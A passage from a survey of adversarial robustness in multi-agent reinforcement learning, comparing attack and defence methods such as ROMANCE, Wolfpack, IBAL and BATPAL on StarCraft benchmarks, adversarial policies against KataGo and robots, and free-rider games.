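An early method, M3DDPG, limits the size of the changes and not their number. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, start from MADDPG, in which each agent $i$ has a critic $Q_i$ that takes everyone's actions as input. Each agent then trains as if all the others were acting against it:

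$$\max_{\theta_i} \; \min_{a_j,\, j \neq i} \; Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N), \qquad a_i = \mu_i(o_i)$$

Here $x$ is the information available in training, and $\mu_i$ is the agent's policy, with weights $\theta_i$. The inner minimum is too expensive to compute exactly when actions are continuous. M3DDPG replaces it with one gradient step that moves every other agent's action in the direction that lowers $Q_i$ fastest:

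$$\hat a_j = a_j - \alpha_j \,\|a_j\|\, \frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{a_j} Q_i$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the method is plain MADDPG. A larger $\alpha$ trains the policies to be more robust but makes learning harder. Li, Wu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Scaling the step by $\|a_j\|$ keeps it from being too large when the action is small. They also found that smaller changes to teammates' actions improved the policies, although in principle only opponents' actions need to be changed.

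M3DDPG was tested in four simple two-dimensional games, each with two or three cooperating agents and one opponent. In every game, M3DDPG teams beat MADDPG opponents more convincingly than MADDPG teams did. In a harder test, each team was frozen and a new opponent was trained from scratch to lower the team's reward. The M3DDPG teams again kept more reward than the MADDPG teams in all four games. These tests changed the opponent's behaviour but not the teammates', so they are only indirect evidence about a team with a corrupted member.

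A single gradient step also finds only the worst action nearby. Suppose another car has its throttle at 0.5. Easing off slightly would delay the learning car a little, while full throttle would cause a crash. The gradient points towards easing off, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the learning car trains against a throttle of 0.45 and never experiences the crash. Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may do badly against drastically different opponents. *ROMAX* (2021) adds that the value after one step is only an upper bound on the true worst case, so the training can overestimate what the policy guarantees. M3DDPG is still used as a defence against altered actions. *SAJA* (2025) adapts it to a critic shared by all agents, with a step coefficient of 0.001 for the critic's update.

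### Attackers that pick their moments

In StarCraft, an agent's actions are separate commands, such as "move north" or "attack enemy 3", that can't be altered slightly. ROMANCE, Yuan and colleagues' method, therefore replaces whole actions and limits the number of replacements.

Its attackers learn only whom to strike and when. At each step, an attacker picks one agent or nobody. A fixed rule then makes the victim take the action that its own QMIX network values least:

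$$\hat a^i = \arg\min_{a^i} Q_i(\tau^i, a^i)$$

where $\tau^i$ is the agent's history. An attacker trained simply to lower the team's reward tends to spend its budget in the opening seconds. ROMANCE discourages this by penalising the attacker for departing from a reference policy $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that rarely attacks. The best attacker under this penalty chooses option $x$ with probability

$$v(x \mid s, k) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, \exp\left(\frac{\bar Q(s, k, x)}{\lambda}\right)$$

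where $\bar Q$ is the attacker's own expected return and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy waits 95% of the time and strikes each of five agents 1% of the time. Striking a given agent then becomes more likely than waiting only if it gains the attacker at least $\lambda \ln 95$, or about $4.6\lambda$, more than waiting would.

To keep the team from learning the answer to one attacker, ROMANCE maintains an archive of them. In each generation, the algorithm:

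1. selects several attackers from the archive, favouring those that do the most damage;
2. trains them further, with a bonus for choosing different victims from one another in the same situations;
3. adds each new attacker if it differs enough from its nearest match in the archive, and otherwise keeps one of the two at random;
4. removes the oldest attacker when the archive is full.

The team's training against the selected attackers alternates with these updates. This population has an explicit reward for variety, unlike the populations of adversaries described earlier, whose variety comes mostly from different starting weights. On one map, the team did noticeably worse when Yuan and colleagues set that reward's weight to zero or close to it.

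When an attack drew one unit away at the start of a battle, a plain QMIX team continued its assault, but the ROMANCE team had learned to pull back until the unit rejoined. Later in the battle, when an attack stopped the team's healer from healing, healthy units moved forward to shield a dying one.

Yuan and colleagues tested their teams on six SMAC maps against new attackers from separate runs of the same method. Averaged over the maps, plain QMIX won 32% of battles and teams trained on random action disturbances won 53%. Teams trained against a single learned adversary won 58%, those trained against an ordinary population of adversaries won 70%, and those trained with ROMANCE won 83%. The ROMANCE team also kept its lead when attackers were allowed more attacks than in training. On a map with five units a side, it won 81.6% of battles with the eight attacks allowed in training. With fourteen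 attacks, it won 41.5%, and no other team won more than 18.6%.

### Striking the agents that come to help

When an adversary overrides one agent's actions, teammates can help by waiting for that agent or shielding it, but only if they can still act. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack that overrides one agent's action for a single step and then, for the next three steps, overrides the actions of the agents most likely to help it.

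The algorithm picks the first victim at random. It then predicts which teammates would adapt to help, rather than observing which ones do. It measures how much the attack lowers the team's estimated value, $Q_{tot}$, and calculates how one learning update to recover that loss would change each other agent's action values. It converts each agent's values before and after the update into probabilities and compares them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The $m$ agents with the largest changes become the next victims.

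The algorithm also chooses when to attack. It uses a Transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, to predict the coming states, and from these it estimates the total fall in $Q_{tot}$ over the four steps of an attack. It is more likely to attack at the current step if the predicted fall is large compared with those for the next 19 steps.

The defence, WALL, trains QMIX agents under this attack. In one replay, agents that had not been attacked moved up to protect both the first victim and its helpers. A plain QMIX team attacked at the same step lost all its units.

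The strongest attacks did not produce the best defence. Choosing the first victim at random trained more robust teams than choosing the agent whose loss would hurt most, because the team met a wider variety of attacks. Concentrating attacks too narrowly on the most damaging moments also reduced robustness. On a map with eight marines a side, attacking three helpers worked better than attacking four, because attacking four disrupted the team so much that it learned less.

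### Random disturbance against worst-case training

The Wolfpack experiment compared seven ways of training a QMIX team on six SMAC maps, with five random seeds. Every method started from the same kind of pretrained team and trained for another three million steps. The attackers in the tests came from separate runs. The table gives mean win rates in per cent over the six maps:

| Training | No attack | Random actions | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack |
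|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random actions | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| One learned adversary | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| Population of adversaries | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

WALL trained on the Wolfpack attack, so its 93.4% under that attack is unsurprising. Its results in the two columns before Wolfpack are better evidence of robustness, because there it beat teams that had trained on the attacks being tested.

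The other six methods were trained without Wolfpack attacks, and the most successful of them was training on random actions. It did not reduce the team's performance in undisturbed battles, and it beat training against a single learned adversary by 11 points. One possible reason is that the learned adversaries in this comparison attacked one agent at a time, so the team could learn to depend on a few helpers. Random actions disrupted the helpers as well as the other agents, which may have left the team less dependent on any of them.

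The ranking varies between maps:

| Map | Plain QMIX | Random actions | ROMANCE | WALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines a side | 31.0 | 57.4 | 34.8 | 90.8 |
| 3 Stalkers v 3 Zealots | 84.4 | 91.0 | 98.6 | 99.8 |
| 5 mixed units a side | 39.8 | 60.4 | 62.4 | 92.2 |
| 8 marines a side | 11.4 | 40.4 | 28.6 | 83.6 |
| 9 mixed units a side | 59.2 | 68.4 | 81.2 | 98.8 |
| 10 units a side, with a healer | 10.4 | 63.6 | 48.8 | 95.0 |

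Random training beat ROMANCE on three maps and lost to it on the other three. Its results also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 30 points on the smallest map. In repeat comparisons with two related algorithms, ROMANCE's population of adversaries beat random training under Wolfpack, averaging 65.0% to 61.5% across the six maps with VDN and 61.4% to 53.2% with QPLEX. Random training still beat the single adversary with both algorithms, though by only two points with QPLEX. Searching for the worst single-agent attack took more work than random training and gave the team little or no extra protection against a coordinated attack, but these results don't establish that random disturbance is better than worst-case training.

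The experiment probably also overstates how much stronger Wolfpack is than ROMANCE's attackers. Both attacks get the same number of steps, but Wolfpack can replace several actions per step. With eight marines, it can replace up to ten actions in four steps, while ROMANCE's attackers can replace only four. On the two smallest maps, Wolfpack strikes only one helper, so both attacks can replace the same number of actions. Plain QMIX did much worse under Wolfpack than under ROMANCE's attackers on one of these maps (31.0% against 66.5%) but better on the other (84.4% against 72.4%).

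ROMANCE's attackers also seem weaker in the Wolfpack experiment than in the original study by Yuan and colleagues. On the map with five units a side, eight attacks cut plain QMIX's win rate to 26.7% in the original study, but only to 54.0% in the Wolfpack experiment.

### Cutting the link between two groups

ROMANCE and Wolfpack both choose the actions with the lowest estimated value. Lee and colleagues, from largely the same research group as the Wolfpack work, argue that these estimates are unreliable for actions a good team rarely takes. The resulting attacks often make a unit move back and forth aimlessly. At ICML 2026, Lee and colleagues presented interaction-breaking adversarial learning (IBAL), which instead attacks the influence agents have on one another.

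It measures influence by mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With entropy $H(X) = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(X)]$ as the measure of uncertainty, the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$, given background knowledge $Z$, is

$$I(X; Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y, Z)$$

Suppose exactly one of two vehicles goes at a time, and each is equally likely to go. Before seeing the first vehicle's action, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about the second's. Seeing it removes that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the two actions is one bit. If each vehicle instead flipped its own coin to decide whether to go, the first vehicle's action would reveal nothing about the second's, and the mutual information would be zero.

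At the start of each training episode, IBAL splits the team at random into a group $G_1$ and a group $G_2$ that is at least as large. The influence of $G_2$ on $G_1$ has two parts:

$$I(o^{G_1}_{t+1}, a^{G_1}_t ; a^{G_2}_t \mid \tau_t) = I(o^{G_1}_{t+1} ; a^{G_2}_t \mid a^{G_1}_t, \tau_t) + I(a^{G_1}_t ; a^{G_2}_t \mid \tau_t)$$

The first part is how much $G_2$'s actions affect what $G_1$ observes next, and the second is how closely the two groups' actions are linked. The attack reduces each part separately.

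To attack observations, IBAL uses a trained network to estimate how much each of an agent's inputs depends on the other group's actions. It then sets the inputs with the highest scores to zero, so that they carry no information. In StarCraft, these were the inputs that describe the other group's units, so the attack hides each group from the other during training.

For actions, a second network predicts what $G_2$ will do, with and without $G_1$'s actions as input. With some probability at each step, the attack replaces $G_1$'s actions with those that change the prediction least. In battles this usually means retreating. A marine that should advance with the others falls back, and a healer moves away from the units it should heal. The probability of replacement can rise by a tenth each time the team wins at least 80% of its battles, so the attack gets stronger as the team improves.

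Hiding information worked better than distorting it. On the eight-marine map, Lee and colleagues replaced the zeros with Gaussian noise or fast gradient sign errors in the same inputs. The win rate in a test with disrupted cooperation fell from 88.4% to 78.1% with noise and to 38.5% with gradient errors. They suggest that distorted inputs still carry some information about the other group, so the agents get less practice at acting without it.

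### Hidden, missing and weakened units

Lee and colleagues tested QMIX teams on the same six maps after ten million further training steps. The table gives their results as percentages, averaged over the maps and rounded to whole numbers. The "one missing" test disables a random unit, which stands still for the whole battle, and the "weakened" test lowers every unit's starting health by 15%.

| Training | No attack | Gradient errors | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One missing | Weakened |
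|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 97 | 74 | 40 | 6 | 25 | 66 |
| Gradient errors | 97 | 97 | 61 | 9 | 33 | 77 |
| ROMANCE | 98 | 84 | 64 | 14 | 40 | 73 |
| WALL | 98 | 89 | 92 | 14 | 38 | 79 |
| IBAL | 99 | 93 | 86 | 86 | 80 | 88 |

A team trained on gradient errors in its observations handled those errors almost perfectly but won only 9% of battles under the interaction-breaking attack. WALL did little better, at 14%. IBAL's win rate stayed above 85% under attacks it had not trained on, although WALL beat it under Wolfpack on four of the six maps. In this comparison, ROMANCE did slightly better than random-action training under Wolfpack (64% against 60%), the reverse of the earlier result.

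The interaction-breaking attack has a much larger budget than the others, which may explain much of the collapse. Wolfpack attacks for four or eight steps in a battle. On the three smallest maps, the interaction-breaking attack replaces the chosen agent's action at every step and also hides information. On the larger maps, it acts on a quarter of the steps but can control up to four agents at once. A team that loses to it may have lost the use of one agent for the whole battle, as in the early attack on a single agent's observations. A fairer comparison would give every attack the same number of replaced actions.

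That larger budget also makes the attack good preparation for losing a unit. If an agent keeps retreating and its teammates cannot observe it, they have to fight as though it were absent. On the five-unit map, IBAL won 81.7% of battles with one unit disabled, while no other method won more than 8.3%. In a replay from the eight-marine map, after one marine was lost, damaged marines fell back, a healthier one held the front and the survivors concentrated their fire. On the three-marine map, where the loss was harder to make up for, IBAL won 25%. With two units missing, no method could win on the four smaller maps, but IBAL won 71.0% and 58.1% on the two largest, compared with 50.0% and 27.1% for WALL.

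Robust coordination helped less when the units were weaker. With eight marines, IBAL won 89.8% of battles after a 15% cut in health but only 20.0% after a 20% cut. Perhaps the larger cut means each marine survives one shot fewer, which cooperation can't fully offset.

IBAL also took less time to train than the other learned attacks. It averaged about 56 hours, compared with 100 for both ROMANCE and WALL and 47 for plain QMIX.

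Each of the three StarCraft studies found that its own defence did best overall. ROMANCE led in 2023, but WALL then outperformed it against both ROMANCE's own attackers and Wolfpack. WALL in turn won only 14% of battles against the attack introduced with IBAL. Researchers choose the attacks, tune their own method and run their competitors' code, which can unintentionally favour the newest defence. None of the three studies shows how IBAL fares against an attacker designed to defeat it.

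Almost all of this evidence also comes from simulated combat, where the enemy follows a fixed program and losing one unit can decide an even fight. Lee and colleagues tested one task without combat, in which agents on a grid gather food that is often too heavy for one of them. With 15 agents, the interaction-breaking attack cut plain QMIX's success rate from 96% to 54%, but cut IBAL's only from 99% to 96%.

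SMACv2, a newer version of the StarCraft benchmark, was harder for IBAL. It changes the units and their starting positions between battles, so a team gains less from memorising a sequence of moves. Without an attack, IBAL had the highest win rate on all three maps, between 52% and 78%, but the interaction-breaking attack reduced this to between 33% and 50%. Training against broken cooperation therefore helped in varied battles too, but the team was still much more vulnerable than the results on the original maps suggest.

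## Hostile agents that act throughout an episode

A hostile agent follows its own policy from the first step of an episode to the last. It may be an open opponent or a traitor inside the team. Training against brief overrides of a teammate's actions does little to prepare a team for such an agent. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, tested a StarCraft team trained with ROMANCE, which assumes that only a limited number of actions are replaced. In battles with five mixed units a side, the team won 97% when undisturbed but only 5% when one member worked against it throughout.

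### Opponents that win by behaving oddly

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that an opponent can beat a well-trained agent without altering that agent's sensor readings or commands. The victims were simulated robots trained by self-play on two-player games for at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze a victim's policy and trained a new opponent against it, as in one half of the alternating loop. This method requires playing against the victim but not access to its network. The opponent trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim.

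In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker to reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without touching it.

Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain this, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the runner's reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games but lost to the ordinary blocker in 78%. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, much as an attacker that falsifies readings does, although it left the readings accurate.

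An adversary that can only move its own body has less freedom than one that edits the victim's readings directly. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. Kneeling worked very well against one victim but less well than ordinary play against two others. Adversaries also did much worse when both robots were four-legged, perhaps because a four-legged body has fewer joints to arrange in confusing ways.

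Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary could no longer handle the ordinary blocker, while one retrained against both lost to the ordinary blocker 57% of the time, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had, but they did so by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues took this change of tactic as a hopeful sign that retraining had removed the confusion, and that more rounds of it might protect against a range of adversaries.

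### Go programs and the attack that keeps coming back

Later work on the board game Go tested that hope. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It plays better with more search per move, which is measured in visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the superhuman threshold at 64 visits.

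Several of the same researchers had earlier trained an adversary that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, even though amateurs can beat the adversary. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This works because KataGo incorrectly evaluates how much danger the ring is in. Humans can easily learn both the attack and the defence.

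KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against it, using 8% of the compute that the defence had used, and raised the adversary's win rate to 92%.

They also tried the alternating loop, with nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The final program lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. Its weakness was again to new ones:

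| Defence | New adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from a tenth attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
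| Nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

The last row reports a test of one possible cause, KataGo's convolutional network. Such a network builds its judgements from local patterns, so it might misread a long ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer instead, and it had the same weakness. Self-play is therefore a likely cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

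More search made the separately trained adversary almost useless against the nine-round program, and the defences generally made attacks take more compute to find. But each defence worked against the rings used in its training and not against rings of a slightly different shape, which a human would treat as the same problem. Finding attacks was also the slow part of the loop, using 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Searches that use less compute might help. Samvelyan describes one, MADRID, which looks for settings in which a fixed policy fails, without having to train an adversary.

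Evidence from 2026 is thinner. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports a livestream in which Ke Jie, winner of eight major titles, said that deliberately senseless play still beats the best Go programs, even when the program starts nine stones ahead. This is a player's anecdote, with no win rate. By contrast, the top-ranked human, Shin Jin-seo, played solid, cautious moves when he beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, but he started two stones ahead, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

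Go should be a favourable case for robustness. The adversary can only make legal moves, the program is far stronger than any human in normal play, and preparing for the worst opponent need not conflict with playing well, because every opponent is trying to win. In a team that may include a traitor, preparing for the worst teammate can conflict with playing well.

### Why worst-case training can break up a team

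Suppose two robots work in a warehouse. A heavy crate earns the team 10 but needs both of them, while a light crate earns 3 and needs only one. A loyal partner always helps with the heavy crate, and a traitor never does. The first robot has to choose:

| Choice | Loyal partner | Traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy crate | 10 | 0 |
| Light crate | 3 | 3 |

Under a worst-case objective, the robot compares 0 with 3 and always picks the light crate, which keeps it safe but gives up cooperation. If 5% of partners are traitors, the heavy crate would earn 9.5 on average, so the worst-case policy earns 6.5 less per crate to guard against a rare event. The heavy crate earns more on average until the chance of a traitor passes 70%.

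M3DDPG and ROMAX treat every other agent as an adversary. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, call this overly conservative, because an attacker is unlikely to control the whole team.

Agents also learn poorly from partners whose sabotage is unrestricted. In tests with the cooking game Overcooked, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* found that a partner trained only to lower the score reduced it to zero whichever cook it was paired with. Several standard adversarial methods failed during training because the agents learned to sabotage their own score.

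Phan and colleagues instead made only some of the team's agents hostile in their methods RAT (2020) and RADAR (2021), which Kazari and Dán describe briefly. The other agents still have partners worth cooperating with, so training does not push them towards working alone. RADAR also uses value decomposition, the approach behind QMIX.

But a mixture of partners does not by itself solve the warehouse problem. If 5% of partners are traitors, the best fixed choice is the heavy crate, which earns the robot nothing while it is paired with a traitor. A robot that could tell loyal partners from traitors would earn 10 with a loyal partner and 3 with a traitor.

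### Keeping a belief about each teammate

Li, Guo and colleagues give each agent a belief about which agent, if any, is hostile. They model the team as a Bayesian game, in which players do not know one another's *types*. At the start of an episode, each agent $i$ receives a type $\theta^i$, which is 0 if it is loyal and 1 if an adversary controls its actions. Types stay fixed during the episode, and at most one agent is hostile. Loyal agents see only their own observations, so they have to infer the other agents' types from their behaviour.

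By the analysis of Li, Guo and colleagues, earlier methods such as those of Phan and colleagues use the same prior probabilities $p(\theta)$ however the episode unfolds. Game theorists call this an *ex ante* solution:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big]$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the adversary's policy and $V_\theta$ the team's expected return when the types are $\theta$. The alternative, an *ex interim* solution, replaces the prior with the probabilities given the agent's history $H$:

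$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big]$$

Bayes' rule supplies those probabilities. In the warehouse, suppose a traitor is four times as likely as a loyal robot to turn away from the heavy crate while approaching it. (Loyal robots sometimes turn to avoid obstacles.) With a prior of 5%, the odds of a traitor are 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19. Each turn multiplies these odds by 4:

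| Turns seen | Odds of a traitor | Belief | Expected reward from the heavy crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% | 9.5 |
| 1 | 4 to 19 | 17% | 8.3 |
| 2 | 16 to 19 | 46% | 5.4 |
| 3 | 64 to 19 | 77% | 2.3 |

The robot should keep cooperating after its partner turns away suspiciously once or twice, then switch to the light crate after the third time, when the expected value of cooperating drops to 2.3, below the guaranteed 3. Ordinary behaviour lowers the odds that the partner is a traitor. If loyal robots turn away at 10% of steps and traitors at 40%, each step without a turn multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds.

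Li, Guo and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists when the states, observations and actions are finite, though the policies may have to be random. They also prove that the belief converges to the true types as the episode length tends to infinity, so the *ex interim* policy does at least as well against the worst adversary as the *ex ante* one. This result is less useful for short episodes, because a vehicle at a junction may need only one hostile move to cause a crash.

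A careful traitor can also slow the inference. If it turned away no more often than a loyal robot, the belief would stay at 5%, but the traitor would have to pass up many chances to do harm. The factor of four also depends on an assumption about how traitors behave. EIR-MAPPO, the algorithm that Li, Guo and colleagues built on this theory, learns its model of traitors from an adversary trained to minimise the team's reward, so a hostile agent with a different aim may leave different evidence.

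### Adversaries with unknown aims

A thief who controls a warehouse robot might steer crates towards an exit, and a robot with a software fault might have no aim. Neither behaves like a saboteur, so the best response to a saboteur may work badly against either of them.

Kazari and Dán extend the Bayesian game to cover this. An agent's type is now any number from 0 to 1, where 0 stands for a loyal agent, 1 for one that minimises the team's reward, and the values between them for agents that pursue other rewards. A designer cannot train against infinitely many types, and the team could never observe an adversary's reward function anyway. It can observe how much harm the adversary does. Kazari and Dán therefore group adversaries by the severity of their effect on a reference team that trained without any adversary:

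$$\eta = \frac{V_{\max} - V}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}$$

An adversary's severity is $(V_{\max} - V)/(V_{\max} - V_{\min})$, where $V_{\max}$ is the reference team's normal return, $V$ is its return with this adversary, and $V_{\min}$ is its return with the most damaging one. On the five-unit StarCraft map, $V_{\max}$ was 15.3 and $V_{\min}$ was 4, so an adversary that lowers the return to 11 has a severity of 4.3/11.3, or 0.38. If the severity scale is divided into four equal bands, this adversary falls in the second.

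Their method, BATPAL, trains one adversary per band. Each one learns to do as much harm as possible to the *current* team, $\pi$, while its effect on the *reference* team, $\pi_0$, stays within the band's limits $l$ and $h$:

$$\min_\rho V^{\pi,\rho} \quad \text{subject to} \quad l \leq V^{\pi_0,\rho} \leq h$$

The adversary $\rho$ therefore plays two sets of episodes, one with each team. When its effect on the reference team falls outside the limits, the update first brings that effect back within them.

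The bands also limit how far a cautious policy can fall short of the best possible response. Against any adversary in band $k$ of $K$, the reference team earns at least $V_{\max} - \frac{k}{K}(V_{\max} - V_{\min})$. A policy that maximises the worst-case return within the band can guarantee at least as much, so its return is at most $\frac{k}{K}(V_{\max} - V_{\min})$ below that of the best response. On this map, that limit is about 2.8 points for the mildest of four bands, compared with 11.3 if a single band covers all adversaries. The proof assumes that the team observes the whole state and knows which band it faces.

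In practice the team has to infer the severity band. At the start of each training episode, the algorithm picks a hostile agent and a severity band at random, or leaves the whole team loyal. A recurrent network learns to estimate from an agent's history who is hostile and how severely, using true labels that the simulator provides. The policy, trained with MAPPO, takes the resulting belief as an extra input.

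This procedure approximates a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. At every point in the game, each agent's policy must be optimal given that agent's beliefs, and those beliefs must follow from Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

Kazari and Dán tested the teams against three adversaries that none of the teams had faced in training. One minimises the team's reward, and the other two also try to behave normally so that their teammates are slower to detect them. The table shows win rates in per cent on the five-unit map. Gen-Maxmin trains against an adversary that is hostile about half the time, and RAP is the population method described earlier.

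| Training | No adversary | Open sabotage | Slightly disguised | More disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 96 | 0 | 10 | 38 |
| Gen-Maxmin | 98 | 22 | 12 | 57 |
| RAP | 94 | 20 | 21 | 74 |
| EIR-MAPPO | 96 | 35 | 27 | 56 |
| BATPAL | 98 | 72 | 52 | 71 |
| Trained for the known adversary | 100 | 75 | 83 | 90 |

BATPAL won twice as often as any other general method against the open saboteur, without losing performance in normal battles. Kazari and Dán say it has almost no regret against unseen attacks, meaning that it nearly matches a team trained for that specific adversary. The win rates support this for the open saboteur (72% for BATPAL, 75% for the specially trained team) but not for the slightly disguised one (52% and 83%).

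The advantage varies between tasks. With ten units a side, BATPAL averaged 88% against the three unseen adversaries, RAP 80% and EIR-MAPPO 72%. On an eleven-marine map, BATPAL won 29% of battles against the adversary from EIR-MAPPO's training, while EIR-MAPPO won 51%. In a food-gathering task with no adversary, EIR-MAPPO's normalised score was 0.59, against 0.97 for plain MAPPO and 1.00 for BATPAL, so holding a belief evidently does not guarantee that a team will keep cooperating.

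When Kazari and Dán removed the belief from the method, the win rate against the open saboteur fell from 72% to 33%. Only the belief network was recurrent and the policy network was feed-forward, so removing the belief may also have removed most of the agents' memory. Surprisingly, a team that received the true type during training did no better, at 34%. Perhaps it learned a separate fixed response to each training adversary, while a team with uncertain beliefs had to learn responses that work across several.

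Replacing the four learning adversaries with four different but fixed ones lowered the win rate to 42%. Using three bands instead of four lowered it to 16%, which suggests that the number of bands needs careful tuning. Training took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as plain MAPPO and slightly longer than EIR-MAPPO.

Kazari and Dán seem to have tested every team against the same three unseen adversaries. This is an easier test than the one the Go programs faced, where the adversaries were trained against the finished defence.

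Training against more than one traitor is harder because there are more possible groups of traitors. A team of ten has 10 possible lone traitors but 120 possible groups of three. Kazari and Dán trained a ten-unit team for three traitors by treating the traitors as one compound agent. The team won 32% of battles against two open saboteurs, compared with 24% for RAP, but no method won any battles against three.

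### Free-riders

Some agents lower the team's reward without aiming to. A vehicle that never gives way at a junction saves its own passengers time by delaying everyone else. If the other vehicles always yield, it keeps this advantage indefinitely, but if they never yield, they lose time even when nobody is taking advantage of them.

Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, studies this dilemma in a game with six agents and 100 steps. At each step there is one unit of a resource, and every agent either claims it or yields. A lone claimant takes the whole unit. If $m \geq 2$ agents claim, each receives

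$$\frac{1-c}{m}$$

where $c$ is the fraction that the conflict destroys. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has collected least. With $c = 0.5$, a worst-off agent that contests a free-rider's claim raises its own share from 0 to 0.25 and cuts the free-rider's from 1 to 0.25. Contesting pays off at that step for any $c$ below 1, but it is pure waste when everyone else is cooperating. The loyal agents therefore have to work out how many free-riders there are, which varies between episodes.

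Savcı's policy, CAN, does this with cross-attention, a network layer that lets each agent weigh the records of all the others. Each record includes how much an agent has collected and how often it has claimed. The policy's response can then depend on how many agents are grabbing the resource, regardless of which agents they are.

Savcı tested each team by freezing it and training a new free-rider against it. The free-rider's share of everything collected, divided by its fair share, gives the ratio $\rho$, so 1 is fair and 6 means that it took everything. This ratio was between 1.90 and 2.24 for teams that had trained against a fixed script that always claims, and between 1.20 and 1.51 for teams that had trained against a league of learned exploiters. The league-trained teams also wasted almost nothing when no free-rider was present.

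The choice of adversarial scheme mattered much less. Savcı compared a single learned exploiter, a population of four and a league at two values of $c$. At $c = 0.3$ all three averaged about 1.48, and at $c = 0.5$ they ranged from 1.18 to 1.46 with overlapping confidence intervals. With only five runs per scheme, a moderate difference could easily go undetected, and Savcı notes that results with the single exploiter depended on the random seed. Still, replacing a fixed opponent with a learning one made a clear difference, as it did for BATPAL.

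Savcı also applied the same league training, with opponents that learn, to three earlier methods for fair teams, each with its own objective. However, none of them was both efficient and hard to exploit once $c$ was above 0.3.

Against CAN, the trained free-rider learned to claim almost nothing for the first three quarters of an episode, then to claim about 65% of the time in the last quarter, when little time remained for the others to retaliate. Retaliation does not deter a free-rider that always claims, whatever the others do. Against the same kind of CAN team, this fixed free-rider scored 1.28 at $c = 0.3$ but 3.93 at $c = 0.9$, where contesting a claim returns only 0.05 of a unit and the loyal agents have little reason to keep doing it. A team that has trained only against free-riders that adapt to retaliation can therefore be vulnerable to one that always claims.

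Larger teams are also slower to notice a lone free-rider, because its behaviour barely changes team averages. When Savcı moved the six-agent policy to a team of 48 with $c = 0.9$, the loyal agents hardly reacted for about 30 steps, and the free-rider took 20 times its fair share. Adding each agent's latest claim to its record, and a part of the network that responds to the most suspicious agent, reduced the free-rider's take to about 7 times its fair share. Most of the remaining excess comes from the first few steps, when the free-rider collects whole units before the other agents have reason to suspect it.

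## Adversaries that choose the physics

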